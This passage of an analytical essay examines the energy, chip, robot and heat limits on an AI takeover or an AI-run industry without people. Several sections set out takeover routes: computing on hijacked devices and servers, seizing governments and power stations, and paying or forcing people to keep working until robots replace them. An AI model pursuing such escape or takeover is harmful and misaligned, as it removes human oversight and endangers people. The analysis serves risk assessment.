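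A more capable system might combine household devices with a few hijacked servers. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which machines with graphics processors did the reasoning for infected devices too weak to run a model. By the Kimwolf estimate, one server with eight H100s provides as much computing as 400,000 television boxes. Someone is likely to be monitoring the use of such a valuable machine. If defenders found the few servers doing the reasoning, the devices that relied on them could run only what their own hardware allowed.

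## An industry run by AI without people

Rented servers, stolen accounts and hijacked television boxes depend on power stations and factories that people run. An AI operating without people would have to generate its own electricity, make its own chips and repair its own equipment. Energy return on investment (EROI) matters most in this case, because the AI would have to build each new power plant with energy from the plants it already had.

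### Taking control and surviving alone

A takeover would not require an industry that runs without people. An AI could gain control of governments, companies and armies while people kept running the mines and power stations, as they usually do under a new ruler. The only extra energy would be for the AI's own computing. The 10 gigawatts estimated earlier for a million agents is 0.05 percent of the world's total energy use of roughly 20 terawatts.

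Surviving without people would be much harder. If everyone stopped work, power stations would soon run short of fuel and spare parts, and nobody would replace broken chips. If a tenth of the AI's remaining chips failed each year, it would have 59 percent of them left after five years and 35 percent after ten. That might be enough time to build an industry, but only if the AI could keep the power on and already had robots. An AI that foresaw this problem could pay or force people to keep working until machines could replace them.

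### How fast a power system can copy itself

EROI sets a limit on how fast an AI could expand its own power supply. Suppose its plants produce P units of energy a year and last T years. They deliver P × T units over their lives, so building them took P × T ÷ EROI units, if all the energy invested goes into construction. An AI that reinvests a share s of its output in new plants can add this fraction of its existing capacity each year:

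(s × P) ÷ (P × T ÷ EROI) = s × EROI ÷ T

About 1/T of the plants wear out each year, which leaves a growth rate of:

g = (s × EROI − 1) ÷ T

For plants that last 30 years, the formula gives:

| Share of output reinvested | Growth with an EROI of 15 | Growth with an EROI of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% a year, doubling in 1.5 years | 13% a year, doubling in 5.2 years |
| 50% | 22% a year, doubling in 3.2 years | 5% a year, doubling in 14 years |
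| 10% | 1.7% a year, doubling in 42 years | shrinks by 1.7% a year |

The system shrinks if the AI reinvests less than 1/EROI of its energy output, or 6.7 percent at an EROI of 15. Reinvesting everything would leave no energy for chips or robots, so the first row is an upper limit.

The formula also assumes that plants wear out at a steady rate. If every plant lasted exactly 30 years, a growing system would consist mostly of young plants and would lose fewer of them. At an EROI of 15, growth would then be about 50 percent in the first row and 2.9 percent in the last.

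An AI that started with 1 gigawatt would need about 14 doublings to match the world's 20 terawatts of energy use. At an EROI of 15, that would take 21 years if it reinvested all its energy output and about 600 years if it reinvested a tenth. An AI that seized existing power stations could skip most of those doublings.

A plant's energy payback time is how long it must run to return the energy spent building it, and equals its lifetime divided by its EROI. In the example with an EROI of 15, this is two years. Estimates for solar power are similar. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives about one year for today's large silicon installations. Using US industrial statistics, he calculates 1.6 years for a whole electricity sector based on solar panels. Zenon's EROI of about 9 for panels in 2015 implies 2.8 years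 if the panels last 25 years. If all its energy output went into building more capacity, a solar power system with these payback times would double in about 9, 13 and 26 months respectively.

### The industrial explosion

The formula leaves out the factories that make the power plants, the robots that work in them, the AI's chips, overnight energy storage and construction time. Some researchers try to include these in estimates of an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more robots and factories with little or no human labour.

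William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought make a simple estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), supposing that a $100,000 robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and brings in five times that salary. The robot would earn back its price in about five months. If the owners spent all the returns on more robots, the number of robots could double within months, and outside investors might speed this up.

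That calculation assumes factories can supply as many robots as anyone can pay for. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, instead estimates how fast production could grow. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and adds the robots and chips needed to replace every worker. If the economy reinvested all its output, it could double roughly every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. If it reinvested half, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be no workers for the new factories, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce.

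Binder's growth estimate is fairly robust to delays and greater equipment needs for mining. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, his starting growth rate would double the economy in about 11 months. Doubling the equipment needed for mining and adding average delays of one month for machines and six months for buildings raises the doubling time to 14 months.

Energy has a larger effect. In Part 4, an automated economy using the present mix of fuels doubles in about seven months, because Binder has also removed buildings and equipment that only human workers need. Switching to solar power lengthens this to 17 months, since solar power plants take longer to reproduce themselves than any other major sector. Making energy free would shorten the doubling time only from seven months to about five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

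### Power plants designed to multiply

Most solar panels are built to last for decades. Making them that durable takes energy that a fast-growing system could use to make more panels, so Binder designs one to last a single year. A thin plastic film holds the light-absorbing layers, and robots roll it out and staple it to the ground. Including iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes about 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

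Over a one-year life, that is an EROI of 35. By the growth formula, a system with this EROI could double in about a week if it lasted one year, but would take over seven months if it lasted 30 years. EROI alone is therefore a poor measure of how fast an energy system can grow.

Factories slow the growth because they also take energy to build. Binder's aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it. In a slow-growing economy, a factory spreads that initial energy over years of output. In a fast-growing one, most factories are new and have produced little. For the whole power system, with time in days, this gives:

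1 ÷ g = 10.4 + 154 × g

The first number is the payback time without factories, and the second term is the extra energy for factories, which rises with the growth rate. Solving for g gives a doubling time of 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise it to 16 days. With 12 days of transport between each stage of production, Binder's designs can still double in a month or less.

These figures are limits for the power system, not forecasts for a whole industry. They assume plenty of capable robots and a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. A catalyst in the batteries has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, but the design requires it to last a year. Binder also accepts that robots, vehicles and chips may take longer to reproduce than power plants do.

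### Robots and chips today

The transition to an automated economy would be slower than its eventual growth. Binder's simulation starts with today's factories and assumes AGI is already available. In the simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Denain and Rivière (2026) are more cautious in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, though production was doubling every six months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that reduce a motor's speed to increase turning force at the robot's joints. Even if every reducer went into a humanoid, current output would supply only about 500,000 robots a year.

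They then imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can suddenly do most manual work. By the end of 2030, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder assumes that one robot working around the clock replaces about four people, so 10 million robots could replace 40 million of the billions of people who do physical work.

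Building the factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. An AI without people would have to fill those jobs with robots it already had. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the possibility that robots help build more robots, speeding up later growth. They identify factories and parts as the main constraints, not electricity.

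*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) suggests a much longer wait. It builds on the observation that physical skills people find easy are often hard for machines. In one example, AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years but physical work only after about 92. These figures imply that an hour of physical work needs 10 million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. The example assumes that the world's AI computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales of AI computing power have done recently, the two waits would be about 2.5 and 20 years. Growth that fast may not last two decades, but the 92-year figure depends heavily on assuming slow growth.

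Chips may be the hardest part of the industry to reproduce. Making the most advanced ones requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these, using parts from thousands of suppliers. In the discussion under Part 1, one commenter argues that the long lead times in chipmaking might hold back the whole expansion, however much money people spend. Binder is sceptical because chipmaking would be a small share of the automated economy's equipment. But a small sector can delay everything else if nobody can expand it faster, as China's shortage of memory chips shows.

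Another commenter points out that older kinds of chip are much easier to make. An AI with enough electricity could use those instead. If the older chips did a tenth as much computing per joule, an agent that needs 10 kilowatts on newer chips would need 100 kilowatts, and a million agents would need 100 gigawatts. Plentiful energy could therefore make an AI less dependent on advanced chipmaking, the most difficult part of the supply chain.

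### How far growth could go

Pueyo's suggestion that scarce elements might limit intelligent machines is most plausible for an industry that keeps doubling. Copper, which Part 1 examines in detail, is one example. Miners now dig ore containing about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900. In an economy ten times as large, ore might contain only 0.15 percent, and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

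An AI could avoid most of that cost by using aluminium, which is far more abundant than copper and can replace it in most electrical equipment. Oil would run short earlier, because building the equipment for an economy four times larger would use most of what remains. The economy would then have to rely on other fuels or on electricity. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview with Binder, likewise presents the scarcity of raw materials as an obstacle but not a hard barrier.

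In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) criticize people who cite physical limits for seldom calculating how much growth those limits would allow. They still think energy and land could be bottlenecks, because an economy may be unable to expand them quickly. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, defining explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 percent in a year.

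Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, do calculate the room left. Energy use starts at 633 exajoules a year and grows at a constant rate r until it reaches a limit:

years to the limit = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ r

Because of the logarithm, a limit thousands of times larger than present use may be only decades away. The table uses their figures, adds a faster growth rate from the EROI formula, and applies their heat calculation to a surface warming of 3°C:

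| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% | Years at 47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the surface by 3°C | 260 | 185 | 37 | 12 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,600 | 300 | 60 | 19 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 22,000 | 333 | 67 | 21 |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,020 | 204 | 66 |

The 3°C row ignores feedbacks such as melting ice, so the true limit is probably lower. However, the times in the 15 percent column are too short, because Nachtrieb and Smith take that growth rate from data centres but apply it to all human energy use. Data centres used only about 1.75 exajoules in 2025. If energy use grew by 15 percent a year from that level, the surface would reach 100°C in about 106 years, not 67.

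### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, this heat will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. It contrasts solar and wind power, which redirect energy the Sun has already delivered, with fossil fuels and nuclear power, which add new heat. It warns that the climate could change abruptly, much sooner than a simple calculation would suggest.

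Waste heat is a tiny problem today. All human energy use amounts to about 0.017 percent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, enough to warm the surface by roughly 0.01°C. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels warms it far more. Still, exponential growth gives Zhu and Zhu some support. If AI used 54 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and its power use kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach the 3°C level in about 20 years. By then it would be using about 260 times as much energy as humanity uses now.

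An AI that used enough energy to reach the limits set by heat or sunlight would already command an enormous industry, whether or not people still controlled it. A takeover might need only a few gigawatts, so it would become possible long before the AI reached either limit.

Such growth would also harm people before it stopped. Covering all the world's land with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times present energy use. A system that doubled every 1.5 years from today's 20 terawatts would reach that size in about 12 years. Farmland would be gone before the AI ran out of sunlight. Machines can also work in temperatures that would kill people and crops.

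Zhu and Zhu nevertheless oppose halting AI, because they think it could save more energy than it uses. In their example, planning better routes for cargo ships might take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. Savings like these could postpone the heat problem but could not offset computing that kept doubling.

### Dependence on people as a safeguard

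Until AI has an industry of its own, its need for human workers gives people some protection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how long this might last, using a mathematical model of natural selection among groups of AI copies. In the model, some copies use part of their resources to help people, so they multiply more slowly. Occasionally a failure hits a whole group at once, and people then decide which copies to restore. If people favour the helpful ones, helping makes a copy more likely to survive such a failure.

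A group of copies could instead invest in repairing itself. In the model, selection favours self-repair over helping people when:

repair capacity gained per unit of growth given up > accuracy × human help per copy ÷ cost of helping people

Accuracy is 1 if people always recognise the helpful copies and 0 if they guess. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people judge correctly 95 percent of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.9. Human help per copy is 1 and helping people reduces a copy's growth by a tenth, so the threshold is 9. Some copies keep helping people below this threshold, but above it selection favours groups that don't help people at all. This can happen without any AI planning it, because groups that invest in self-repair outgrow the others.

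Growth in the number of copies can have a similar effect. If people can provide only a fixed amount of help and the number of copies rises tenfold, each copy gets a tenth as much and the threshold falls from 9 to 0.9. But if AI cannot repair itself at all, a decline in the human population also weakens the AI in the model, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions this prevents it from driving people to extinction.

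The model shows which conditions matter, but its numbers are only illustrative. Energy affects the result only through the cost of self-repair. If energy made up a third of that cost, doubling its price would reduce the capacity gained per unit of growth by a quarter, which better robots could easily offset.

The main weakness of AI's dependence on human-run supply chains as a safeguard is that people are working to end it. Companies want robots that can run factories, to save on wages. Binder argues that restrictions in one country would move the investment to another, and that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. By this reasoning, the dependence will last until machines can do the work, almost regardless of the price of energy.

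Binder may be too quick to dismiss the jobs that resist automation. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That may be true of an economy that includes people. But an AI without people would have to wait until its machines could do every essential task, because a single one they could not do, such as repairing a lithography machine, would make it fail.

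A few extra years of AI's dependence on people could be very valuable if people used them to make AI safer or to detect a takeover attempt. Governments might also prolong the dependence by reserving chipmaking or other essential work for people. But an AI that already controlled those governments could reverse the policy or order the workers to continue.
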